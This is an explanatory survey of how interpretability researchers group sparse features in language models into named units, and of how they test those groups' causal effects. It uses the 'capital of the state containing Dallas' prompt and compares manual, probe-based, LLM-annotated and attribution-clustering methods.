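# Feature groups in interpretability: defining them, measuring their causal effects, and avoiding groups chosen after the results

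## What a feature group is and what it claims

A feature group is a set of internal parts of a neural network that researchers treat as one unit and give one name, such as "Texas" or "say a capital". Researchers use feature groups in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained network turns an input into an output. A language model's billions of numerical parameters are set by training, not by hand, so researchers have to work out afterwards which parts do what. A single answer can involve more than a thousand active parts, so they group those that seem to do the same job, name the group, and then disable or alter it to see whether the model's answer changes as they expected. Researchers who name a group this way make several claims at once, and evidence for one claim is easily mistaken for evidence for the others.

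### Components and features

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) by passing text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between token positions, and a bank of neurons called the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each position. Both add their results to a running vector called the residual stream, which later layers use as input. Here, a component is any internal part that a researcher can intervene on: a neuron, an attention head or a learned feature.

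Neurons and attention heads are the obvious parts of a model to study because the architecture defines them, but they are hard to interpret. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence that both are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron or head responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts.

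Features are the common way around this. A feature is a direction or unit, usually one that a second, auxiliary network learns, that is active on a recognisable kind of input, such as mentions of Texas. One such auxiliary network is the sparse autoencoder. It takes the model's activations at some point and rebuilds them as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary. Training rewards it for accuracy and penalises it for using many features at once. A transcoder has a different task. Given the input to an MLP, it predicts the MLP's output, so its features replace a step of the computation, where a sparse autoencoder's features describe a state. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer version, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. In simplified notation:

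feature activations = JumpReLU(W_enc · x)

predicted MLP output = sum of W_dec · activations, over this layer and all earlier ones

Here x is the residual stream, and JumpReLU is a function that sets everything below a threshold to zero. Each feature has encoder weights, which determine when it is active, and decoder weights, which determine what it adds to the model when active. A researcher can name a feature for what activates it or for what it adds, and the two names do not always match.

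### The Dallas prompt

The running example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a competent model completes with "Austin". A person would take two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. A model might do the same, or it might have memorised the association between Dallas and Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines which of these happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, using the same prompt with "Fact:" in front.

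They used an attribution graph, which shows the features that contributed to one output on one prompt and their estimated influence on each other. The nodes are the active features, the prompt tokens, the candidate outputs, and error nodes for what the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight a_s × w_st, where a_s is the source's activation and w_st is the strength of the connection. The calculation holds the attention patterns fixed at their values on the prompt. This makes the direct effects linear, so the weights of the edges into a feature add up to its total input.

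In the graph for Haiku, "Dallas" features raise "Texas" features, and "capital" features raise "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both raise "say Austin" features, which raise the probability of the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also found direct positive connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, so a shortcut runs alongside this two-step circuit.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, traced the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, using a public dictionary of about 2.5 million features. Because the model is open-weight, others can check the figures. The model gave "Austin" a probability of 0.30. Their graph had 1,182 features after they discarded the least influential ones.

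### Interventions and readouts

An attribution graph describes a version of the model in which the transcoder replaces the MLPs. The original model may work differently, so researchers treat the graph as a source of hypotheses and test them by changing something inside the original model and observing the output.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to a reference value, such as its average over many prompts. Ablating the "Texas" group means running the Dallas prompt with every "Texas" feature switched off. Patching replaces a component's activation with the one it had on another prompt, such as the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Steering sets a component's activation to a chosen strength, such as twice its normal value or the negative of that value.

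When Lindsey and colleagues steered the "Dallas" features to a negative multiple of their normal value, Haiku named other state capitals. When they did the same to the "say a capital" features, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on the "California" features they had found with the Oakland prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". This swap is their best evidence for the intermediate step, because if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, there would be no reason to expect that exchanging one state for another would produce the right new capital.

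To say how large such a change is, a researcher needs a readout, the number in which the effect is measured. The usual choice is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of an alternative:

R = log p(Austin) − log p(Sacramento)

If "Austin" starts at its probability of 0.30 and "Sacramento" at an illustrative 0.003, R is about 4.6. If an ablation leaves "Austin" at 0.05 and "Sacramento" at 0.01, R falls to 1.6 and the effect is −3.0. A negative effect means that the ablated components supported the correct answer. R compares the two answers because an intervention that merely damages the output will also lower the probability of "Austin". The comparison shows whether "Austin" became less likely relative to a plausible alternative.

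### Why the graph needs groups

Among 1,182 features there are nearly 700,000 possible pairs. Most pairs have no edge worth drawing, but enough do to make the graph hard to read. According to Ameisen and colleagues, an unpruned graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, and a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. To read one, a person must look at text examples for each feature, decide what the feature responds to, and remember that while following its edges to the next feature. Eight groups have only 28 possible pairs, which fit in one diagram.

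A single feature is often too narrow to represent what a researcher wants to discuss. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a "say during" feature that was active on all twelve. Each candidate was active on only some of them, and larger dictionaries produced narrower features. Because of this feature splitting, "say during" exists in their dictionary only as a group. They call a feature group inside an attribution graph a supernode. To calculate the arrow between two supernodes, they sum the input from the sending group to each feature in the receiving group, then average over the receiving features, giving more weight to those that get more of their input from outside their own group.

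Birardi and Paulo used an automatic method to place 458 of the 1,182 features in the Dallas graph for Gemma-2-2B into eight groups: capital, state, Texas, Dallas, Austin, say "capital", say "Texas" and say "Austin". A human annotator had earlier published a grouping of the same graph on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, with 21 features in five groups (Birardi and Paulo's appendix counts 22). By Birardi and Paulo's measure, 53% of the influence from the prompt to the output passes through the automatic groups, compared with 30% through the human ones. Both versions leave out most of the graph's features, so a diagram of either is a selection from the graph as well as a summary of it.

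### Membership, label and effect

Anyone who calls a group "Texas" and reports the effect of removing it makes three claims. The membership claim is that the group's components belong together. The label claim is that the name correctly describes what they represent or do. The effect claim is that removing them changes the output in the way reported. Any one of these claims can be false while the other two are true, and the Dallas prompt includes an example of each case.

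Ameisen and colleagues' working standard for a supernode is that its members should generally promote each other and that their effects on later nodes should have the same sign. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in a late layer of Haiku that would fail this standard if it were grouped with the "say Austin" features. Like them, it is active just before "Austin" is due, but it lowers the probability of "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features like this regulate the model's confidence, but say they are unsure. A researcher who sorts features by when they are active could easily put this one in the "say Austin" group. The label would still suit the group as a whole, and removing all the members together would still make the correct answer less likely, as long as the other members outweighed this one.

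The mistake would show up only in the member effects, the changes in the readout when each member is ablated alone. The wrongly included feature would have a positive member effect, while the others would have negative ones. The joint effect, the change in the readout when all members are ablated together, would hide this difference.

Whether a feature belongs in a group also depends on the prompt. One of the "Texas" features in Haiku responds to text about law and government in Texas. Lindsey and colleagues reasonably count it as a Texas feature on the Dallas prompt, where its connection to law hardly matters, but on a question about state legislation it might belong in a different group. Ameisen and colleagues knowingly include such features. Their "Michael Jordan" group, from a prompt about basketball, includes a feature that is more strongly active on the word "synergy" than on the player's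 name. A claim that features belong together is therefore a claim about one prompt, and researchers need new evidence to use the same group on others.

**Label.** Birardi and Paulo describe a feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B that is active on the Dallas prompt at the word "is". From that prompt alone, it looks like a detector for "is". They then ran it on five related sentences, where it was active on "is", "the" and "as", each time shortly before the word "capital". The strongest activation, more than ten times that on the original prompt, was on a "the" directly before "capital". They relabelled the feature as one that promotes the word "capital". If a researcher had collected several such features and called the group "is", the explanation would be wrong, but the features would still belong together and ablating them would change the readout by the same amount.

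A subtler case arose when the same two researchers tried to redirect the model from one state to another. Amplifying the features that their method had labeled "Kansas" sometimes made the model write "Hutchinson", a city in Kansas, instead of the target, the state capital Topeka. They concluded that the group seemed to encode Kansas cities in general. An inaccurate label like this can go unnoticed for a long time because the group's effect is close to the expected one.

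They also tested the labels directly. For each of 49 other states, they tried to change the model's answer from that state's capital to Austin. They took the human annotator's features for the Dallas prompt and amplified those whose names matched the state, the city or the capital. This worked for 38 of the 49 states, but for none when the names were shuffled among the same features. The names evidently helped to pick out the right features. However, the features chosen under the shuffled names also had less than a third of the influence in the graph, and weaker features would have done worse under any name, which is a reason for some caution about the size of the contrast.

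**Effect.** Even if the "Texas" group has the right members and the right label, removing it might not change the answer, "Austin", because the shortcut from "Dallas" could still produce it. The group would then represent Texas without being necessary for the answer. That null result would not be evidence against the membership or the label, though a reader may well take it as refuting all three claims.

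"Removing" a group can mean several different operations. Ameisen and colleagues report that setting features to zero was often too weak to change the predicted answer, so they had to set them to negative multiples of their original values. Strictly, that shows the effect of reversing a group rather than removing it. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, did set groups to zero. They wrote 100 two-step questions about the capitals of states and countries and had a language model group the features of Gemma-2-2B. For 97 of the questions, it produced a group for the intermediate place, the counterpart of "Texas". Setting that group to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling it raised that probability. The two findings are compatible, because the probability of the correct answer can fall without changing which answer the model predicts.

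Even a solid effect does not settle which features belong in a group, because very different groups can pass the same test about equally well. In the 49 attempts to reach the answer Austin, the automatic grouping of the Dallas graph succeeded for 40 states and the human grouping for 38, although the average intervention amplified about 97 features with the automatic grouping and four with the human one. Both counts are best cases, since Birardi and Paulo tried several combinations of groups and several strengths for each state.

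The three claims are similar to the three steps in Sharkey and colleagues' account of reverse engineering networks: decomposing the network into parts, describing the parts, and validating the descriptions. They add that when validation fails, either the decomposition or the description may be wrong. Likewise, if ablating the "Texas" group does nothing, the researcher still has to find out whether the members were badly chosen, the name was wrong, or the model had another route to the same output.

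### From neuron families to supernodes

Interpretability researchers were grouping network components before they used sparse features. In 2020 Olah and colleagues sorted the neurons of vision models into families that detect similar things. They also introduced the notion of a circuit, which Ameisen and colleagues restate as a subgraph of the network whose nodes are directions in activation space and whose edges are the weights between them. In 2022 Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and grouped the attention heads involved by function. Marks and colleagues later built circuits from sparse features and applied them to subject-verb agreement. Over the course of this work, the units to be grouped became finer and much more numerous.

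Researchers made the supernodes of early 2025 by hand. Ameisen and colleagues call the process "inherently somewhat subjective" and describe their manual grouping as an ad hoc way around feature splitting that takes a lot of labour and probably loses information. They tried clustering features automatically, by their decoder vectors and by their connections in the graph, but no automatic method could produce all the groupings they needed. They did not measure how coherent their groups were, and left readers to judge. Lindsey and colleagues describe their diagrams as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications".

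Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they grouped features by the contexts in which the features are active, their effect on the output or their connections, depending on which mattered for their claim about the mechanism. This is sensible in a diagram meant to explain a hypothesis, but it would be a problem in a test of that hypothesis, because the claim would have influenced the choice of evidence. Lindsey and colleagues guarded against the worst form of this problem by fixing their labels and groups before they measured the results of any perturbation.

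Automatic methods followed from late 2025, largely to save time. Patel and colleagues estimate that annotating one graph by hand takes a researcher one to two hours. Birardi and Paulo group features by fixed rules about their activity on related prompts, Patel and colleagues have a language model group features from written descriptions, and Arora and colleagues cluster neurons by their attribution profiles. These methods still rely on human judgement, but earlier in the process. Birardi and Paulo adjusted their thresholds on a few pilot circuits before fixing them for the main experiment. Patel and colleagues have the language model choose how fine the groups should be based on the prompt. For the Dallas question, it might put the neighbouring Southern states in one group and keep Texas separate.

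## Deciding which features belong together

A grouping rule decides which components go in which group. For the Dallas graph in Gemma-2-2B, the rule has to sort 1,182 features into a few groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and leave out the features that explain nothing. The manual and automatic rules compare different properties of the features, and a researcher can count on a group's members being alike only in the properties that the rule compared.

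### Grouping by hand

An annotator usually looks at two displays for each feature. One shows the texts on which the feature was most active, with the activating words highlighted. The other lists the tokens that the feature most promotes and most suppresses, calculated as if its contribution went straight to the output, skipping the layers in between. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, describe these displays as the main evidence behind manual groups in earlier work. According to Patel and colleagues, people also consider a feature's layer, its token position and the flow of influence between features, none of which the displays show, and they often search backwards from the output.

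On the Dallas prompt, such a search starts at "Austin". The annotator examines the features that contribute most to it, finds several that promote the word "Austin", and names them "say Austin". The annotator then follows the edges back from these features to others whose example texts mention Texas, and groups those as "Texas".

The estimate of one to two hours per graph is weakly supported. Patel and colleagues got it from researchers who worked on the original attribution graphs, and Birardi and Paulo got a similar figure the same way. Neither team timed any annotators. Even with that much time, a person groups few of a graph's features. Patel and colleagues compared their method with 15 human-annotated graphs of Gemma-2-2B, in which the annotators had placed an average of 33.7 features in 6.6 groups. A graph at the same pruning level has roughly 585 features, so the annotators had grouped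 about 6% of them.

A small hand-picked group can still work well, as the human grouping of the Dallas graph did in the attempts to change other capitals to Austin. But there is no measure of how closely two annotators would agree, because each published comparison uses only one human grouping per graph. A difference between the human and automatic groups could therefore be smaller than the difference between two people's groups.

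The displays also have a weakness that Arora and colleagues call locality bias. An annotator reads the highlighted word and a few words around it, but the cause of the activation may lie further back. To measure this, they took 128 random neurons from each layer of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, found the 20 texts that activated each neuron most, and estimated how much of the activation came from each earlier token. The eight preceding tokens accounted for the activation well only in the first three layers. Effects on the output can also be distant. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a predicted token was at an earlier position than the one where the model made the prediction. These results are for neurons, and learned features may behave differently, but an annotator who labels a mid-layer component from a short snippet will probably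 miss part of what activates it.

### Grouping from written descriptions

Patel and colleagues use a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, to group features. They first have it describe each feature in the pruned graph. For each feature, the model receives five example texts and the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses, and returns a short label with a few words of detail. One feature in the Dallas graph is labeled "say capital city". It is active on words such as "in", "from" and "the" before place names, and promotes "Washington", "Beijing" and "Canberra".

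The grouping then has three phases:

1. The model receives the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, proposes named groups, and assigns features to them. It may leave features ungrouped.
2. It receives the remaining features in batches of 50 and places each in an existing group, in a new group (which the instructions say should be rare), or in none.
3. It reviews the result, merges equivalent groups, moves misplaced features and drops groups that it considers irrelevant.

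The instructions contain much of the judgement that a human annotator would apply case by case. The model must put features that represent a concept, features that promote the word for it, and features that suppress that word into separate groups. It must also discard most groups that describe only grammar or punctuation.

The main advantage is price. A heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features costs about 5 cents, and a graph of 585 features costs about 60 cents. Patel and colleagues used this method to annotate 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia. At the lower price, that comes to about $50, compared with 1,000 to 2,000 hours of human work. A second model rated the graphs, and the researchers read the ten that looked most promising and found two of them interesting. In one, the model being studied completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and many of the active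 features concerned rivers, although the sentence doesn't mention water. When the model was allowed to continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River".

Patel and colleagues used two tests to measure whether the groups are coherent. For both, a language model first writes a description of the group from the descriptions of its members. In feature detection, another model call receives the group description and ten feature descriptions, and must pick the one that belongs to the group. In text detection, it receives the group description and ten text excerpts, and must pick the five that activate members of the group. The averages over the 15 human-annotated graphs were as follows.

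| Grouping | Features per group | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Language model, top 50 features | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Language model, top 100 features | 7.1 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Language model, all features | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | not reported | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | not applicable | 10% | 50% |

The automatic groups seem clearly better than the human ones on feature detection, but this test favours them because the language model sorted the features by their descriptions, and the test measures whether descriptions match. Each group's description was also written from a set of feature descriptions that includes the correct answer, which may be why even random groups score above chance.

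The score also depends on the wrong answers, which come from the features that the grouping left out. A human annotator leaves out most of the graph, including many features that would fit one of the groups, so a supposedly wrong answer may also fit. When the language model sorts the whole graph, the features left out are those it classified as irrelevant, so the right answer is easier to identify. This would explain why the score hardly changed between the top 50 features and the top 200 (81.9%), then rose to 93.4% when the model sorted all of them.

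Text detection depends less on the wording of individual descriptions, and on that test the human groups and the top-50 groups do equally well. Patel and colleagues repeated both tests with two other models as judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The automatic groups still scored higher on feature detection, but the human groups scored slightly higher on text detection. The safest conclusion is that the automatic groups are about as coherent as the human ones.

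The method's 97 successes on the 100 questions about capitals also call for caution. Patel and colleagues counted a success when a group's label matched the intermediate state or country, and they checked for false matches by hand. But the annotating model sees the prompt and the three most likely answers, and anyone who reads "The capital of the state containing Birmingham is" and "Montgomery" can supply "Alabama" without looking at the features. Patel and colleagues anticipated this and told the model to name groups only from the descriptions. They do not report a run with the prompt hidden from the annotating model, which would show how well it followed that instruction.

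There is some evidence that the model did not simply invent the missing step. In one of the three failures, the pruned graph contained no feature for the intermediate place, and the model created no group for it. Switching off the intermediate-place groups it did create also made the correct answer less likely, which would be surprising if their features were unrelated to the place. A less obvious problem arises in the last phase, when the model drops groups with no clear connection to the expected reasoning. If a network reached "Montgomery" by a route nobody would guess, the model might well drop the features on that route.

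Patel and colleagues conclude that their detection scores measure a grouping's internal coherence, not whether it reveals anything about the computation. They ran their method on about 200 addition problems to see whether its groups would reveal a structure that Lindsey and colleagues had found. In that structure, a language model adds two numbers along parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the sum and one that computes the last digit exactly. A language model sorted the names of the resulting 1,885 groups. Of these, 1,228 referred to surface tokens such as particular digits or the plus sign, 542 to producing a number, and only 12 to any arithmetic mechanism. Yet on a sample of 20 of the graphs for these problems, the groups scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection.

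The method also requires components with readable descriptions. On the capitals questions, the model found a group for 60.2% of transcoder features but only 21.6% of the MLP neurons in the same network. For "The capital of the state containing Burlington is", it found a "Vermont" group among the features but not among the neurons.

### Grouping by responses to probe prompts

Birardi and Paulo measure features instead of reading their descriptions. They have a language model extract the main concepts from a prompt, such as the city, the state and the capital, and write four or five short probe prompts about them. For Dallas, these include "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". For every feature, they record where in each probe it is most active and how strongly.

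From these records they calculate an activation signature, a set of seven summary numbers for each feature. The numbers describe how often the feature peaks on the same token, how many different tokens it peaks on, whether those tokens are function words (such as "is", "the" and "of") or content words, and how concentrated the activation is. The measure of concentration is

(peak activation − mean activation) / peak activation

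with the median taken over the probes on which the feature is active. A feature with a peak of 10 and a mean of 1 scores 0.9, because it responds to a few tokens and ignores the rest. With a mean of 6 it would score 0.4, because it is active almost everywhere.

Fixed rules then give each feature one of four roles. The rules apply in this order, and the first match counts:

1. **Dictionary.** The feature peaks on the same token in at least 80% of the probes and has no more than one distinct peak token. An example is a first-layer feature that is active on "iPhone" and almost nothing else.
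2. **Say-X.** It peaks on function words with at least 90% confidence, its strongest response to a function word exceeds its strongest response to a content word by at least half of its maximum, and it is in layer 7 or later.
3. **Relationship.** Its concentration is below 0.45.
4. **Concept.** It mostly peaks on content words, but on several related ones. A feature for the painter Edward Hopper, for instance, is active on "Edward", "Hopper" and "painting". Features up to layer 3 that get this far count as dictionary features by default.

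Anything left over goes into a bin for review and out of the analysis.

The program names each feature according to its role. It names dictionary and concept features after the content word on which they are most active, and does the same for relationship features but adds "related". For a say-X feature, it looks for a content word within seven tokens of the function word, searching forwards from "is" or "the" and backwards from "of". The layer-20 feature that looked like a detector for "is" was named "say capital" in this way. Features with the same role and name form a group if that role and name hold on at least 60% of the probes.

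The first version of the method, from 2025, had three categories: semantic, relationship and say-X. The 2026 version splits semantic into dictionary and concept, making four. Features in a group must share a role as well as a name, so changing the list of roles can move features between groups even if the model stays the same. To check whether four is the right number, Birardi and Paulo ran standard clustering methods on the signatures of about 8,000 features. The best number of clusters was 8, 10 or 13, depending on the method. When they forced the number to four, the clusters matched the rules only moderately, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.51 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match). Across the four subject areas, the index ranged from 0.24 for paintings to 0.60 for products. They describe the four roles as a deliberate simplification of a finer structure.

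The exact thresholds seem to matter less. Moving each of the four main thresholds by 10% changed the role of between 0.05% and 1.5% of the features, although the paper's limitations section lists threshold sensitivity as unmeasured. The result suggests that few features lie close to a boundary, but it doesn't show that the boundaries are in useful places.

The main argument for fixed rules is that anyone can check them. If a feature is in the "Texas" group, a reader can find the measurement and threshold that put it there, change the threshold, and run the procedure again. One prompt takes 14 to 24 minutes on a single modest GPU, including graph generation. As evidence that the groups are meaningful, Birardi and Paulo report swap experiments in which the labelled groups redirected the model far more often than random sets of features did.

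But naming features after tokens causes some odd results. The tokeniser splits "Huckleberry" into pieces, so the features for Huckleberry Finn fall into a group of 64 called "Finn" and another of 65 called "uckleberry". A detector for Rhode Island is named "Island". The procedure also relies on a list of 87 English function words. When Birardi and Paulo tried it on a French prompt, the groups were incoherent until they added French function words to the list.

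The rules have two further limits. First, the probes cover only concepts that the language model extracted from the prompt and, where available, the answer, so a feature for any other concept is named after whichever probe word activated it most. Second, the rules don't measure a feature's effect on the output. They label a feature "say capital" because it is active shortly before the word "capital" in a sentence the model did not write, without testing whether the feature makes the model more likely to produce that word.

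### Clustering by attribution profile

Arora and colleagues designed ADAG to compare components by their causes and effects. They apply it to the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, though it would work on learned features too. For each prompt, they keep the neurons that contribute more than a small threshold to the five most likely next tokens, and calculate two profiles for each of them:

input attribution of token i = x_i · ∂m/∂x_i

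output contribution to answer j = m · ∂logit_j/∂m

Here m is the neuron's activation, x_i is the embedding of the i-th token in the prompt, and logit_j is the model's score for the j-th candidate answer before scores are converted into probabilities. The input profile estimates how much each token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the output profile estimates how much the neuron raised or lowered each candidate's score. If a neuron's activation is 2 and the gradient of the "Austin" score with respect to that activation is 0.3, the neuron's contribution to the score is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Both profiles cover the whole prompt, which avoids the locality bias of the manual displays.

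The next step is to decide how alike two neurons are. On each prompt where both appear, Arora and colleagues calculate the cosine similarity of their input profiles and of their output profiles. Cosine similarity is 1 for profiles with the same pattern, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. They set negative values to zero, take the harmonic mean of the two numbers, and average over prompts:

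S_ij = average over shared prompts of 2ab / (a + b)

a = max(0, similarity of the input profiles)

b = max(0, similarity of the output profiles)

The harmonic mean is high only if both of its inputs are. If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5, but the harmonic mean is 0.18. If one neuron promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, their output similarity is negative and is set to zero, which makes their score for that prompt zero however similar their inputs are.

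Finally, spectral clustering turns these pairwise scores into groups. It treats the neurons as points in a network whose links have the strengths S_ij, and forms the matrix

L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2)

where D is a diagonal matrix with each neuron's total similarity to the others. The eigenvectors of L with the k smallest eigenvalues give each neuron a position in a space with k dimensions, in which strongly linked neurons lie close together. An ordinary clustering algorithm, k-means, then divides the points into k clusters. Dividing by D keeps neurons with many strong links from dominating the result.

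The researcher has to choose k, the number of clusters. Arora and colleagues set it by hand, at 64 for the questions about state capitals and at 20 for prompts about medical advice. They used three measures to compare their procedure with alternatives on the capitals data. The first is the standard deviation of cluster sizes divided by their mean, which is 0 if all clusters are equally large and close to 8 if one of 64 clusters holds nearly everything. The second, the silhouette score, compares a neuron's similarity to its own cluster with its similarity to the nearest other cluster, on a scale from −1 to 1. The third is the share of neuron pairs within a cluster that have opposite effects on every candidate answer.

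| Method, with 64 clusters | Imbalance of sizes | Silhouette | Opposing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean (ADAG) | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean, negatives set to zero | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| Harmonic mean, without dividing by D | 3.05 | 0.20 | 11.7% |
| Ordinary mean, without dividing by D | 2.04 | 0.27 | 5.2% |
| K-means on the joined profiles | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |
| Ward clustering on the joined profiles | 5.18 | −0.05 | 12.4% |
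| Spectral clustering with a distance-based similarity | 7.12 | −0.18 | 22.5% |

The table is good evidence that ADAG works better than the standard methods, which put most of the neurons into a few huge clusters and mixed neurons that work against each other. It is weaker evidence that the clusters are natural units. A silhouette of 0.19 means that many neurons are nearly as close to another cluster as to their own, and with 16 clusters the score falls to 0.07. The measures also depend on the method. Arora and colleagues calculate the silhouette from the same profiles they cluster, and they chose the harmonic mean because it separates opposing neurons.

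They then have language models describe each cluster's typical inputs and outputs, and score each description by how well another model can predict the profiles from it alone. On eight groups of neurons researchers had assembled by hand for the Dallas question, the automatic descriptions did about as well as an expert's for inputs (an average correlation of 0.77 against 0.78) and better for outputs (0.81 against 0.65). The comparison favors the automatic descriptions a little, because their score is the best of 20 attempts. Going from 5 attempts to 20 raised the score substantially in a separate check on the input descriptions.

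The wording of a label can also vary more than a reader might expect from such a score. In the paper's appendix, a cluster with the same members is labelled "Huntington state names" in the ablation table and "West North" in the description table, so citations should give a cluster's number as well as its label.

Ablating the clusters one at a time on the Dallas question gave sensible results. The model normally assigns "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Without the cluster "capital city first token", its output was "Texas". Without "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7% and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Removing a cluster that suppresses southern capitals raised "Austin" to 98.4%. Removing most of the other clusters made little difference.

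The "Dallas Texas" cluster shows a drawback of comparing neurons in this way. Manual groupings separate "Dallas" from "Texas" because researchers want to know whether the model identifies the state as a step toward naming the capital. ADAG seems to have combined them, judging by the cluster's label. This would be unsurprising, because a neuron that represents Texas on this prompt is active because the prompt contains "Dallas", so tracing its input back leads to the same token as for a neuron that represents the city. If both neurons also promote "Austin", their profiles are nearly identical. The method would then merge two successive steps of a computation into one group, and relabeling the group could not separate them.

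Using effects to form groups also makes later ablations less informative. A neuron's output contribution estimates what the model would lose without that neuron. If a researcher groups neurons that promote "Austin" and then finds that ablating them on the same prompts makes "Austin" less likely, the result mainly confirms that the estimate was accurate. The same holds when researchers assign roles to attention heads by intervening on one head at a time. Groups formed from descriptions or activations are less likely to share a function, but researchers learn more from ablating them.

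### Simpler ways to cluster

Two simpler kinds of clustering need no attribution graph. A researcher can group features that tend to be active together across a large collection of texts, or features whose decoder vectors point in similar directions. For sparse autoencoder features at a single layer, either calculation takes a few lines of code, and neither depends on the prompt under study. This is useful in a test because the researcher cannot have adjusted the groups to suit the prompt.

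Both measures can mislead. Features for "Dallas" and "Cowboys" would often be active in the same articles about American football, though only the "Dallas" feature helps to find the capital of Texas. Co-activation also works badly for features that have split. Several narrow "Texas" features may each respond to different mentions of Texas, so they are rarely active together even though a researcher would want to combine them.

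Decoder vectors describe only the immediate change a feature makes. Features in different layers can do the same job with different vectors, because later layers will process them differently. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering by decoder vector, among other automatic methods, but gave these up and grouped features manually. Simple clustering is still worth running as a baseline for a more elaborate method. Birardi and Paulo did not include this baseline, arguing that the field has no standard method for clustering features.

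### Similar meaning, different function

Most of these rules assume that features which respond to the same thing also do the same thing. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, provide the most direct evidence on how far this assumption holds. They tested whether a single feature has the same effect each time it is active, rather than comparing pairs of features. This is the easier condition to meet, because if one feature's effect changes from prompt to prompt, two features with the same description can hardly be relied on to have matching effects.

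They distinguish value-like features from pointer-like features. A value-like feature is tied to a fixed piece of information, such as the country a city is in. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying an earlier word. The terms come from programming, where a variable can hold either a value or the address where a value is stored.

The experiments used Gemma-2-2B and three sparse autoencoders of different designs, called ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka Batch TopK, each with about 65,000 features trained on the residual stream after layer 12. To find pointer-like features, Hoang and colleagues gave the model four kinds of task:

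- In literal copying, a string of random words appears twice, and the model has to repeat the word that followed it the first time.
- In word labelling, the prompt attaches labels to sets of random words, and the model has to find the set in a new list and give its label.
- In rule completion, the prompt states rules about invented categories, such as "Every storpist is a stopin", and the model has to apply them.
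- In translation, the prompt gives a few examples and the model has to translate another word. This task is mixed, since the model must also know the vocabulary.

Each task had 50,000 examples from 1,000 prompt families, and the unmodified model answered every example correctly. A feature qualified as pointer-like if it was active at the final token on at least 90% of all examples, and on at least 90% of the questions in at least 90% of the families. Between 4 and 78 features qualified, depending on the task and autoencoder. To find value-like features, the researchers instead searched for the features needed to change a city's country without changing its other attributes. This search selected 12,900, 2,828 and 3,654 features in the three autoencoders, none of which had qualified as pointer-like.

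Hoang and colleagues tested 12 pointer-like groups, one for each combination of four tasks and three autoencoders. They ablated each group at the final token and measured how many answers stayed correct. An autoencoder never reproduces the model's activation perfectly, so they added the missing part back to ensure that any new wrong answers came from ablating the features. For comparison, they ablated 20 random sets of the same size, whose features were active about as often and as strongly as those in the group.

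Removing each group reduced accuracy more than removing its random sets did on average. The drop in accuracy ranged from 4.3 percentage points, for copying with the ReLU autoencoder, to 82.1 points, for rule completion with Matryoshka Batch TopK. In the word-labelling task, removing nine TopK features reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing the random sets left it at 93.6% on average. The groups therefore have a joint function, although the selection rule was based only on when the features were active.

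The function's apparent size depends heavily on the autoencoder. On the same word-labelling task, the same rule gave a drop of 23.5 points with ReLU and more than 80 points with the other two designs. At the lower end, the copying group for ReLU left accuracy at 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for its random sets. This difference is statistically clear but has little practical importance.

**Effects across contexts.** The researchers then removed one feature at a time, in up to 64 contexts where it was active, and recorded the change in the model's scores for the whole vocabulary:

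effect in context c = scores without the feature − scores with the feature

Removing a feature subtracts its decoder vector, multiplied by its activation, at the point of intervention. If later layers passed this change on unaltered, the effects in different contexts would all point in the same direction and differ only in size. Hoang and colleagues tested for this pattern by averaging the cosine similarity between effects over every pair of contexts. Where they didn't find it, they looked for looser patterns, such as effects that vary along a few directions.

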